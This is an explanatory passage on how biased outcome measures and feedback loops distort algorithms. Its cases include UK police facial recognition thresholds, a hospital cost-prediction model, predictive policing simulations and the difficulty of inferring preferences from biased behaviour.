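A false match harms the person in the custody photograph, who is usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the person police are looking for, so who is harmed also depends on whose faces police search for. The laboratory estimated who would be the top wrong match at a threshold of 0.70 if searches followed the mix of people arrested in England and Wales. Black women would make up 9% of these matches, although they were only about 1% of the people arrested in the laboratory's figures.

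Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, from an earlier review by the same laboratory. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, describes what followed, based on internal documents. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. According to the council's documents, this greatly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex. It also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads" and that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit". The council reversed the decision the following month.

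Counting possible matches is a poor way to measure success because a match to the wrong person counts as much as a match to the right one. The second formula applies here if *t* is the share of searches in which the wanted person is in the database, *q* the chance that the software returns that person, and *f* the chance of a false match when the person isn't there. Suppose police run 100 searches and 15 of the people they want are in the database. At the laboratory's rates, a threshold of 0.90 gives about 14 correct matches and no false ones. Lowering it to 0.70 gives 15 correct matches and about 28 false ones. The share of searches that return a possible match triples, from 14% to 43%, but the software correctly identifies only about one more person.

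The forces may still have been right to complain. The volunteers' photographs were mostly good, and a strict threshold would probably miss many more correct matches on blurred CCTV images. To judge the complaint, the chiefs would have needed to know how many of the lost matches were correct, and they could not learn that from the number of searches that returned results.

In this case people changed a setting and then changed it back, without retraining a model on officers' feedback. The complaints still determined how the system handled the people in its database, and they were about the number of leads, an outcome that improves when the software makes more false matches.

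### The Home Office's reply and the replacement

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test acknowledged that the software was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It also said that, at the setting police use, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. Neither the Home Office nor the chiefs' council would tell Wilding and Boffey what the setting was. In the laboratory's results, the rate of returning the right person reaches 99% only at threshold settings of 0.80 or below, where the differences in false matches between groups are large.

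The main defence was human review. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must look at every possible match and treat it as intelligence, which means finding other evidence before they act. The police reissued their training and guidance on these checks, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the system. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner at the ICO, the data protection regulator, called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO about the bias, despite regular meetings.

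Human review does not always catch a system's errors. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary 100 miles away after a facial recognition match, even though he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day, according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. His photograph was on file only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. In Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, Thames Valley Police accept that bias in the technology may have led to the burglary arrest, but rule out racial profiling because officers had assessed the images themselves.

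In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account. In a small number of cases, officers had relied too heavily on a match and acted inappropriately. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), from a company that sells face comparison software, gives the inspectors' figures for the year to March 2026. Police ran 291,341 searches, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That is higher than the 2024 figure of 56%, but the two figures may not cover the same kinds of search, and neither shows how often the match was correct.

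In March 2026 the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026) said in *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, that forces would test a replacement made by the company Idemia in operation in the coming months, as part of a £26 million national system. By November the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said that forces could begin to adopt it in 2027. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes Cognitec as saying that upgrades to its own product since the police version have greatly reduced bias.

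The November announcement describes the Idemia software as "without bias". The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test makes a narrower claim, that at some settings accuracy does not differ significantly between groups. The old software also had a setting with no false matches for any group, and the police gave up a stricter threshold because it produced too few leads. Jones explained that a chief constable chooses the threshold on behalf of all forces, weighing fairness against the need to find true matches. If forces keep judging the system by its leads, that chief constable will face the same pressure to loosen the threshold, even with better software.

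### Predicting cost instead of illness

An American hospital program made a similar substitution, using the money spent on patients' care as a measure of illness. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied commercial software that selected patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The software scored patients using their insurance claims but not their race. At the hospital they studied, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

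Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that the Black patients' diabetes, hypertension and other illnesses were more severe.

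The developer had trained the software to predict the next year's medical costs, and it did this well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distance, inflexible jobs and distrust keep some Black patients away from care, and that doctors may treat Black patients differently when they do come.

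Cost is therefore illness multiplied by spending per illness, and spending per illness was lower for Black patients. Suppose a hospital spends $3,000 a year on each condition a white patient has and $2,500 on each condition a Black patient has. Even if every cost is recorded correctly, a program that takes everyone who will cost $15,000 or more will accept white patients with five conditions but require Black patients to have six.

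The researchers then trained three new models on the same patients and inputs, each with a different target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Because only the target differed, the comparison isolates its effect unusually well. The developer confirmed the original bias in a national set of about 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it found that a target combining health and cost reduced the bias by 84%, measured as the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores as white patients.

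A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy. A condition enters the count only when a doctor diagnoses it, so patients who seldom see a doctor will look healthier than they are. If Black patients are less likely to receive a diagnosis for the same illness, even the model with the best target in this comparison would underestimate their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues could partly check this with laboratory results, but those exist only for patients who were tested.

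### Predicting pain instead of a doctor's grade

Some of the same researchers later used patients' own reports of pain as the outcome. Doctors usually judge osteoarthritis of the knee from an X-ray, using the five-point Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which dates from the 1950s and is based on studies of white British patients. Black patients in the United States report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something in the knee that the grade doesn't measure.

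In *An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested these explanations with data on 4,172 people with knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. They trained a neural network to predict, from an X-ray, how much pain the patient had reported in that knee. They then applied it to people who were not in the training data and measured how much of the racial gap in pain remained between patients with the same predicted severity.

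The doctors' grades accounted for 9% of the gap in reported pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43%. If Black patients reported ten points more pain on average, the gap would be 9.1 points among patients with the same grade and 5.7 points among patients with the same network score. Knee replacement usually depends on both pain and visible damage. Pierson and colleagues estimated that using the network's score to judge the damage would raise the share of Black patients' knees eligible for surgery from 11% to 22%. Networks trained without Black patients explained less of the gap.

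The 43% has another possible explanation. In *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed that neural networks can identify a patient's race from X-rays of several parts of the body, which human experts cannot do. A network trained on pain could in principle detect that a patient is Black and predict more pain on that basis alone. That would account for much of the gap even if the network had found nothing new in the knee. A harder test is whether the score predicts which Black patients hurt more than others, or which of one person's knees hurts more, because race is the same on both sides of these comparisons.

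### What patients' reports can and cannot fix

A medical cost is recorded only if a patient makes an appointment, a doctor orders a test or treatment, and the hospital bills for it. A patient's own report of pain requires fewer steps and does not depend on a doctor's grading. But the knee data were good partly because a research study had asked every participant the same questions on a schedule. A hospital that relied on pain mentioned during ordinary appointments would again miss people who do not make them.

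People also use pain scales differently. If patients in one group have learned that complaining doesn't help, they may report a 4 where others would report a 6. Because the whole group shares this habit, it does not average out over many patients. A network that can recognise the group from the X-ray will then learn to predict too little pain for those patients. Patients' reports are of little use for high blood pressure or an early tumour, because many patients feel nothing.

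Patients may report pain differently once their treatment depends on what they report. The people in the knee study could not get an operation by reporting more pain. Patients who know that a high score leads to surgery have a reason to exaggerate their pain if they want the operation and to understate it if they fear it. How much pain a patient feels is also different from how much an operation is likely to help. A network trained on pain may find damaged knees that doctors overlook, but the surgeon still needs records of how earlier operations turned out to know which of those patients surgery will help.

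### Testing a proposed outcome

Before training on an outcome, a designer can ask who records it, who can withhold it, and whether errors in the record fall equally on different groups. Suppose a school system wants to predict which children need help with reading, and proposes to use teachers' past referrals to a specialist. Teachers record this outcome, and they can withhold it by not referring a child. Parents can withhold it by refusing the referral. A child whose parents know how to press for help is more likely to be recorded as needing it.

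The school system cannot answer the question about errors from its records, just as arrest files could not separate how often people offended from how closely police watched them. It needs an independent measurement, such as a reading test given to a random sample of all children, referred or not. Suppose it finds that teachers had referred 60% of the struggling readers in one group and 30% in another. These are the values of *q* in the first formula. If teachers referred few children who read well, dividing each group's referral rate by its *q* gives roughly the true share of struggling readers in that group.

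This corrects the totals for the two groups, but it doesn't show which of the unreferred children need help. If the overlooked children differ from the others, for instance because they are quiet in class, a model trained on referrals will keep missing them, however well the designer adjusts the group averages. If the school system can afford it, testing every child and training on the results would be better. The designer should then ask the same questions about the reading test, which may underrate children who speak another language at home.

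## Police patrols that generate their own training data

When a police force uses a model to plan patrols, its officers find crimes in the places where the model sent them. This creates a feedback loop, in which the system's decisions determine the data it is next trained on. A reading test, by contrast, gives a school the same kind of data each year, whatever the school's model predicted the year before.

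The cycle starts when software uses records of where and when past crimes took place to forecast where crime is most likely the next day. Commanders send patrols there, and the officers record offences that nobody would have noticed on an unpatrolled street. The software then treats these new records as evidence of where crime happens.

R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a commentary from July 2026, traces the popularity of such forecasts to the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working on them with federal officials. The program that researchers have studied most is PredPol, which borrows its formula from the study of earthquakes. Each recorded crime raises the expected crime rate in its area for a while, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks:

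rate at time t = μ + the sum of θωe^(−ω(t − t_i)) over earlier crimes

Here μ is the area's background rate, t_i is the time of an earlier recorded crime, θ is the number of further crimes expected to follow it, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades. The formula has no term for how much time police spent in the area, so it cannot separate offending from police attention.

### An urn with two colours

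*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the cycle with one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every crime on record in A and a black ball for every crime on record in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the current estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer will patrol A tomorrow. The paper counts the system as successful if an area with 60% of the crime ends up with 60% of the patrols.

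They also assumed that an officer finds crime at the area's true rate on every visit. Nobody in the model is prejudiced, so any new distortion comes from the cycle itself.

If the two areas have the same crime rate, each should get half of the patrols. But the share of red balls settles at a value that depends on the starting records and on luck. This value is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every split between the areas is equally likely. With 600 red and 400 black balls, the long-run share of red will almost certainly lie between 56% and 64%. If those 600 records exist only because police used to watch A more closely, years of patrols will not correct the mistake. On average, the share stays where it began, so when crime rates are equal, the cycle preserves an old bias without adding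 to it.

Unequal rates give a more extreme result. Suppose a visit to A has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. A should get 47.6% of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run it gets none. When the officer finds a crime, the chance that it is in B is

n_B × 0.11 / (n_A × 0.10 + n_B × 0.11)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls for each area. From an even start this is 52.4%, which is B's true share of crime. But once 52.4% of the balls are black, the chance rises to 54.8%, because B now benefits from its slightly higher crime rate and from extra visits as well. The more black balls there are, the more often the officer goes to B to find others.

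The theorem gives only the end point, and reaching it can take a very long time when the rates are this close. Starting from equal numbers of balls, A's records would have to grow about a thousandfold before B received even two-thirds of the patrols. No police force keeps one forecasting system long enough for that to happen. A larger difference in crime rates speeds up the process, and so does deleting old records, because this removes the early, more balanced ones.

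### Adding residents' reports

Police also learn about crime from residents who call them. A resident can report a burglary whether or not an officer was nearby, so these records don't depend directly on yesterday's forecast. Ensign and colleagues added them to the urn, giving a weight w_d to incidents that patrols discover and w_r to incidents that residents report, with the two weights adding up to 1. The share of red balls, *x*, settles where new balls arrive in the same proportion as the balls already in the urn:

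x = (w_d·x·d_A + w_r·r_A) / (w_d·x·d_A + w_d·(1 − x)·d_B + w_r·r_A + w_r·r_B)

In this equation, d_A and d_B are the rates at which visiting officers discover crime, and r_A and r_B are the rates at which residents report it. The table shows the share of patrols that A eventually gets if all these rates match the true crime rates.

| Crime rates in A and B | A's true share of crime | Patrol discoveries only | 90% weight on discoveries | Equal weights | Residents' reports only |
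|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 47.6% | 0% | 37.6% | 46.4% | 47.6% |
| 10% and 30% | 25.0% | 0% | 4.7% | 17.7% | 25.0% |

Some patrols continue in A because crime reports add red balls even if no officer goes there. With equal weights, the remaining error is about one percentage point when the areas have similar crime rates, and much larger when the rates differ more. Ensign and colleagues observe that forecasts are most useful to police when crime rates differ, which is also when the feedback loop does the most harm.

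### Oakland's drug records

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records from Oakland, California. To find out whether police data misrepresent crime, they needed a measure that did not come from the police. They chose drug use because a national health survey covers it. They combined the survey's answers with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the census, to estimate the number of drug users in each part of the city.

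Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in areas around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and not white. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then had the algorithm forecast drug crime for every day of 2011, and counted who lived in the places it marked for extra patrols. The algorithm targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at one and a half times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar in all three groups.

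This disparity came from the old records, because the simulated patrols had not yet found anything. To add the feedback loop, Lum and Isaac increased the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and untargeted places then grew much larger than in the original simulation.

Critics objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime, and that people do not always use drugs where they live. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. Lum added that the feedback result doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use, since even representative records would become unrepresentative once patrols added to them. That is right, but the result does depend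 on the 20% increase, which Lum and Isaac assumed rather than measured. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, noted that the study did not involve actual predictions. The study is good evidence of what the algorithm does with unbalanced drug records, but weaker evidence of what happens when a police force uses the algorithm to forecast burglaries.

### Discounting what patrols find

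Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction that a force could apply without changing its software. When an officer finds a crime, the force adds it to the training data with a probability equal to the chance that police would have been sent to the *other* area that day. Suppose A and B have equal crime rates, but the officer goes to A on 900 days out of 1,000 and finds 90 crimes there, then finds 10 in B on the remaining days. The force keeps 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves nine from each.

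The drawback is that the force ignores 82 of the 100 crimes its officer found. It could instead keep all 100 and give each a weight inversely proportional to the chance of a patrol in that area, as survey researchers do when they sample some groups more heavily than others. Residents' reports don't need this weighting. Ensign and colleagues adjust the weights of those reports only so that an area doesn't lose influence on days when no officer visits it.

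"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" tested the correction with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. One test compared the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents, which started with 609 and 379 balls in the urn. Estimated rates of drug use implied that the first area should get 56.7% of the patrols. When the urn contained only incidents found by patrols, and 1% of the balls were removed each day to imitate PredPol's limited memory, the first area ended up with all the patrols. Adding residents' reports with equal weight reduced the error but did not remove it. With the correction, the urn appeared to settle at the right share, with or without residents' reports.

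Ensign and colleagues then ran PredPol itself 300 times, simulating a year each time. Without the correction, its forecasts fluctuated wildly from run to run and did not settle at the right share, even when the data included many reports from residents. With the correction, the forecasts were still noisy but varied around the right value.

These tests still assumed that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. The correction adjusts for how often police visit an area, but not for what they do there. If officers search twice as many people per visit in B as in A, they will find more crime in B even if the areas are alike, and the corrected data will still show the difference. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution might not work when the crime police discover doesn't reflect true crime rates. They also expect technical difficulties in a city with many areas, where each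 area has only a small chance of being patrolled.

### Baltimore, where some gaps shrank

A police force that gives up PredPol's software will still have to send its officers somewhere, but critics usually compare PredPol's patrols with an ideal distribution. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) instead compares PredPol with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers to places with many recent crimes. The study simulates two versions of hot spots policing, one using the past month's records and the other using at least a year's.

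Each simulation covered 300 days starting in January 2019, with crimes taken from Baltimore's records. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, two officers had a 75% chance, and so on. Semsar and colleagues tried eight settings, varying the number of officers (40 or 400), whether the data included residents' reports, and whether the systems used all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

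PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest average gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in six settings when measured by police relative to crime, and in five when measured by police alone. But its patrols became less evenly spread among neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month version of hot spots policing and three for the longer version. By the last day, the longer version was detecting the most crime in six settings. PredPol's good averages may therefore depend partly on the length of the simulation.

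The racial gap, measured by police alone, widened in half of the PredPol settings and in a quarter of the settings for each version of hot spots policing. Wherever it shrank, the system had started by sending more police to neighbourhoods of one race and was shifting them towards neighbourhoods of the other. Semsar and colleagues warn that in a longer simulation the gap might close and then reopen in the opposite direction.

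Where PredPol shifted patrols depended on the crimes in its data. When it used only aggravated assaults, it moved patrols towards Black neighbourhoods over time. When it used all crimes, it moved them towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, and several White neighbourhoods, such as Mount Vernon and Canton, often received a larger share of police than of crime. Crime in the real records also shifts between places and seasons, so the steady runaway feedback in the two-area urn model did not always appear.

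The simulation treats Baltimore's police records as a complete list of the crimes committed, so it can't show whether those records were fair. Semsar and colleagues also assumed that residents in every neighbourhood report the same share of crimes, 40%.

### Prejudice and silence among callers

Victims report crime more often in some districts than in others. Semsar and colleagues describe an earlier simulation of Bogotá in which Akpinar and colleagues generated artificial crimes and then removed some to match each district's reporting rate. The software predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims seldom call the police, whatever the true crime rate. The simulation included no patrols, so the error came entirely from residents' reports.

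Calls can also reflect prejudice if people report a Black stranger for behaviour they would ignore in a white one. In the urn model, when a system is trained only on reports, A's share of patrols settles at r_A / (r_A + r_B), which is its share of the *calls*. If two areas have equal crime but people in B call twice as readily, B gets two-thirds of the patrols. The correction for patrol discoveries does not remove this error because it depends on calls being reliable.

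In *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems*, Han, Miller and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the prejudice of callers from that of police. They used emergency calls and police stops from New York for 2018 to 2020 and from New Orleans for 2014 to 2020. Calls led to 62% of the recorded stops in New York and 39% in New Orleans. Within each precinct, they compared how often police then took action, such as using force, against reported people of different races.

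In New York, most of the statistically significant differences were cases where police acted more often against Black and Hispanic people who had been reported to them than against white people who had been reported. In New Orleans, most went the other way. Han and colleagues concluded that the bias probably came from policing in New York and, in New Orleans, from callers who reported too many incidents involving minorities.

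Prejudiced calls against Black people can make police look prejudiced against white people. Suppose callers are quicker to suspect Black people, so that 60 of the 100 white people they report have committed a crime, but only 40 of the 100 Black people have. If police treat both races alike, acting against half of the offenders and a tenth of the innocent, they will act against 34 of the white people and 26 of the Black people. Someone who looked only at what happened after the calls would conclude that police were harsher on white people.

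The data cannot confirm this explanation, because nobody knows which of the reported people had committed crimes. Police prejudice against white people in New Orleans would produce the same pattern, but Han and colleagues set that possibility aside as unlikely. Police and callers could also both be prejudiced against Black people, in which case their effects on the comparison would partly cancel and the result would show only which was stronger. The analysis also assumes that race and offending are unrelated among people in the same context, which in practice means the same precinct. New Orleans has only eight police districts, and each may contain very different streets. The study gives good reason not to treat calls as a neutral measure of crime, but its conclusion that the prejudice comes from callers in one city and police in the other is tentative.

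### The Los Angeles trial

Police in three Los Angeles divisions tested a forecasting algorithm on real patrols between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 target boxes, 500 feet on each side, to patrol when they had time. The map came from either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, and officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) later compared arrests on days with the algorithm's maps and days with the analyst's. The Markup identifies the researchers as PredPol's founders.

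Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the target boxes (p = 0.40). Chance alone could easily have produced the differences they saw. Total arrests in each division also stayed about the same. Inside the boxes, however, police made nearly twice as many arrests on the algorithm's days. In the Southwest division, they made 208, compared with 102 on the analysts' days. The algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime, and the number of arrests per crime was similar or lower.

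The finding about ethnicity is less certain inside the boxes, where police made few arrests. In Southwest, Black people made up 76% of arrests in the algorithm's boxes and 70% in the analysts' boxes. The margin of error on that six-point difference is about 11 points either way, so the trial is consistent with either no effect or a sizeable one.

Even a precise result of zero would show only that the algorithm and the analysts led to similar arrests. If both sent too many officers to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, the ethnic mix would be the same on both kinds of day. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not show whether the arrests themselves were biased. A comparison with randomly chosen boxes, or with an independent measure of offending, would provide better evidence of that.

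The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Each division switched at random between the algorithm's maps and the analysts' maps from day to day, so a crime that officers discovered on one of the algorithm's days could enter the records used to make both maps the following week. A loop that built up over months would have affected both sides of the comparison. To detect one, researchers would need to assign whole divisions to either the algorithm or analysts for a long period and track how their patrols diverged.

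There was less reason to expect a strong loop in Los Angeles than in the Oakland simulation, because the algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report themselves. Brantingham and colleagues note that such a system would, if anything, reinforce patrols where residents call for help. They are pessimistic about systems that use arrests, or offences that officers have discretion to pursue, and here they largely agree with their critics. The trial doesn't contradict what Lum and Isaac found with drug records.

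### Systems in use in 2026

American police forces still use place-based forecasts, such as SoundThinking's ResourceRouter, which directs patrols. The Atlas of Surveillance, a public database of police technology, lists it in Rocky Mount, North Carolina (*Rocky Mount Police Department*), and Worcester, Massachusetts (*Worcester Police Department*). SoundThinking promoted it in a 2026 webinar on patrols that featured a Rocky Mount sergeant. The company says the number of agencies using ResourceRouter has more than doubled, and quotes a police commander in South Bend, Indiana, who credits it with reducing violent crime.

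Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that at least 33 British police forces had used prediction systems, 32 of them to make forecasts about places. On a later campaign page, it says that almost three-quarters of forces "are using" such technology. Some of the systems in that count may have closed by 2026.

SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter FAQs* state that the company's models use only types of crime that the community typically calls in, and leave out those "driven by police presence". The urn model supports this choice, because residents' reports weaken the feedback loop and a system trained only on them would avoid it. The forecasts would still send too few patrols to neighbourhoods where victims have stopped calling the police, and too many to places where residents call about people who have done nothing wrong.

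## Why a learner cannot tell a prejudice from a preference

A resident who calls the police about an innocent stranger may have made a mistake they would regret, or may want people like that stranger to stay away. The police record is the same either way. Recruiters, raters and social media users leave equally ambiguous records.

Suppose a recruiter's scores follow the rule

score = m − 5G

where *m* is an applicant's merit out of 100, and *G* is 1 for members of a certain group and 0 for everyone else. Perhaps the recruiter wants the best staff but underrates this group by five points, and would be dismayed to find out. Or perhaps the recruiter judges merit accurately and is willing to give up five points of it to avoid hiring from the group. The recruiter might even want to favour the group by five points while underrating it by ten. All of these recruiters treat the group worse without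 good reason, but only the second wants to. A machine built to give recruiters what they want should keep the penalty for the second and drop it for the first. Since their scores are identical for every applicant, more scores won't reveal which recruiter the machine is learning from.

### Splitting behaviour into goals and errors

The general version of this problem comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which records how much the person wants each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's errors. If π is the person's complete behaviour, then

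p(R) = π

An observer sees only a person's behaviour, π, and must work out both the goal, *R*, and the planner, *p*, that turns the goal into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any goal is compatible with any behaviour, because some possible planner ignores the goal and produces π regardless. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever a machine then does, its loss under some possible goal would be at least half the largest possible loss.

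When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Some absurd explanations are very simple by this measure. The recruiter might want nothing and apply the scoring rule mechanically, or might want only to obey the rule. Either explanation is barely longer than the rule itself. Reversing both the goal and the planner in any sensible explanation also produces another of almost the same length. For example, a recruiter who seeks merit and usually finds it becomes one who seeks incompetence and usually fails to find it.

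Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation will be longer than the absurd ones, because it must specify the strength of every human bias. This is a conjecture, and human behaviour is so complicated that a full account of goals and errors might be the shortest way to generate it. The mirror-image argument doesn't depend on this conjecture, but a designer could rule out the mirror images by assuming that people usually get more of what they want than they would by chance.

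That assumption still doesn't settle what the recruiter wants. Both of the main explanations contain the number five, and they differ only in whether it is part of the recruiter's goal or part of the recruiter's error. If anything, the explanation in which the recruiter wants the penalty is simpler, because a person who makes no mistakes is easier to describe.

### Assumptions that would settle it

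Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as rational, which it cannot get from observation alone. A designer could assume that group membership is never part of a recruiter's goal, which makes the five points an error by definition. The designer could instead treat what recruiters say after careful thought as their real goal, or assume that people make more errors when they hurry.

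Standard RLHF already contains an assumption of this kind. The formula that converts raters' comparisons into scores treats their errors as random, so it counts any systematic pattern in their choices as a preference. That is why the raters who chose the majority candidate 70% of the time produced a reward model with a 0.85-point penalty.

Knowing how someone reached a decision can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker and has a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but her opponent, Bob, is betting with great confidence. She matches his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and expect to lose because of his confidence. These goals are opposites, but someone who could inspect her reasoning would see which evidence she used. They would still need to know what each part of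 that reasoning referred to, which is much harder with a brain than with a short program.

Economists who study discrimination have a similar problem. The recruiter's penalty could come from dislike, from an accurate belief about average productivity, or from a false belief. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the economics literature from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7% of empirical papers considered false beliefs. Researchers who don't consider false beliefs can mistake them for dislike. The difference matters because better information might correct a false belief but would not change a dislike.

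### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) argues that designers often train a system to predict behaviour when they want to know the state of mind behind it. Its example is an imagined "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and has been limiting it by buying only a few small bags. Because the Doritos always disappear, the pantry orders larger bags. It predicts what the owner eats very well, but the owner ends up eating more Doritos than they want to.

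Kleinberg and colleagues compare behavioural data to sonar. Sonar measures how long a sound takes to return, and a submarine's crew can convert that time into a distance only because they know how sound travels through water. Similarly, a designer needs a model of how wants produce behaviour to infer what people want from what they do. Software that imitates radiologists, for example, learns what they wrote about each X-ray, including what they wrote when tired. Errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift, but the training data typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

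Kleinberg and colleagues define "preferences" as what people would choose if they deliberated more, and they accept that nobody can measure true preferences. This definition is a normative assumption. It is plausible for snacks, but Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that people with a lot of practice in a predictable environment can do better by responding automatically.

Search engines have partly solved one such problem. People click on results near the top of the page partly because of their position, so clicks overstate how useful those results are. Researchers measured this effect with eye-tracking studies, and engineers could then correct for it. Everyone agrees that the effect of position is an error, because hardly anyone wants a result for its place on the page. But people may care who wrote a post or recommended a film.

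### Choosing films in a hurry

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether algorithms pick up more prejudice from quick choices than from slow ones. In their model, the chance that someone clicks on an item is

P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^−u(1 − bg))

where *u* is how much the person would value the item on reflection, *g* is 1 if it comes from someone outside their own group and 0 otherwise, and *b* is a bias that grows when people choose quickly. If u = 1, the chance is 73% for an item from the person's own group. For an equally valuable item from another group, it is 69% with a bias of 0.2 and 62% with a bias of 0.5. The formula works as intended only for items with a positive value. For an item the person would dislike, a larger *b* makes a click more likely.

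Ranking can then exaggerate a small bias, just as always giving the higher-scoring answer does. An algorithm averages over the many reasons for people's choices that are not in the data, then ranks items by the resulting predictions. If it predicts an 18% chance of a click for each film in one set and 17% for each film in another, it will rank every film in the first set above every film in the second.

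In the experiments, people recruited online chose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a real review and a randomly assigned name that suggested the reviewer's race and gender. About half of the participants had five minutes and a clock that counted in milliseconds, and the researchers told them this was not much time. The others had 15 minutes, which the researchers described as plenty. Agan and colleagues then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same held-out participants. The table shows how much of an advantage films had when they were recommended by someone of the participant's own race or gender.

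| Participants | Chosen more often, unhurried | Chosen more often, hurried | Ranked higher, trained on unhurried choices | Ranked higher, trained on hurried choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: 981 people | 1.4 points | 3.1 points | 1.0 places | 2.7 places |
| Experiment 2: 753 white men | 0.8 points | 0.5 points | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

The first experiment supports the theory. People chose about 18% of the films they saw from outside their group, so an advantage of 3.1 percentage points is substantial. In a regression, hurried and unhurried participants differed by 2.1 points, with a standard error of 1.0, which is moderate evidence of a difference.

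In the second experiment, hurrying did not increase the participants' own bias, yet the algorithm trained on their hurried choices was more biased. Agan and colleagues explain that averaging makes a small bias easier to detect. That could explain why both algorithms showed a bias when the choices showed no clear one, but not why the hurried data produced the larger bias. Each ranking came from one trained model, and another sample of 753 men might have produced a different ranking. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), a registration for a larger repeat with 1,600 white men, lists the effect of hurrying on people's own choices as the main outcome. The new experiment was designed to detect an effect as small as 2.1 points, the size of the effect in the first experiment.

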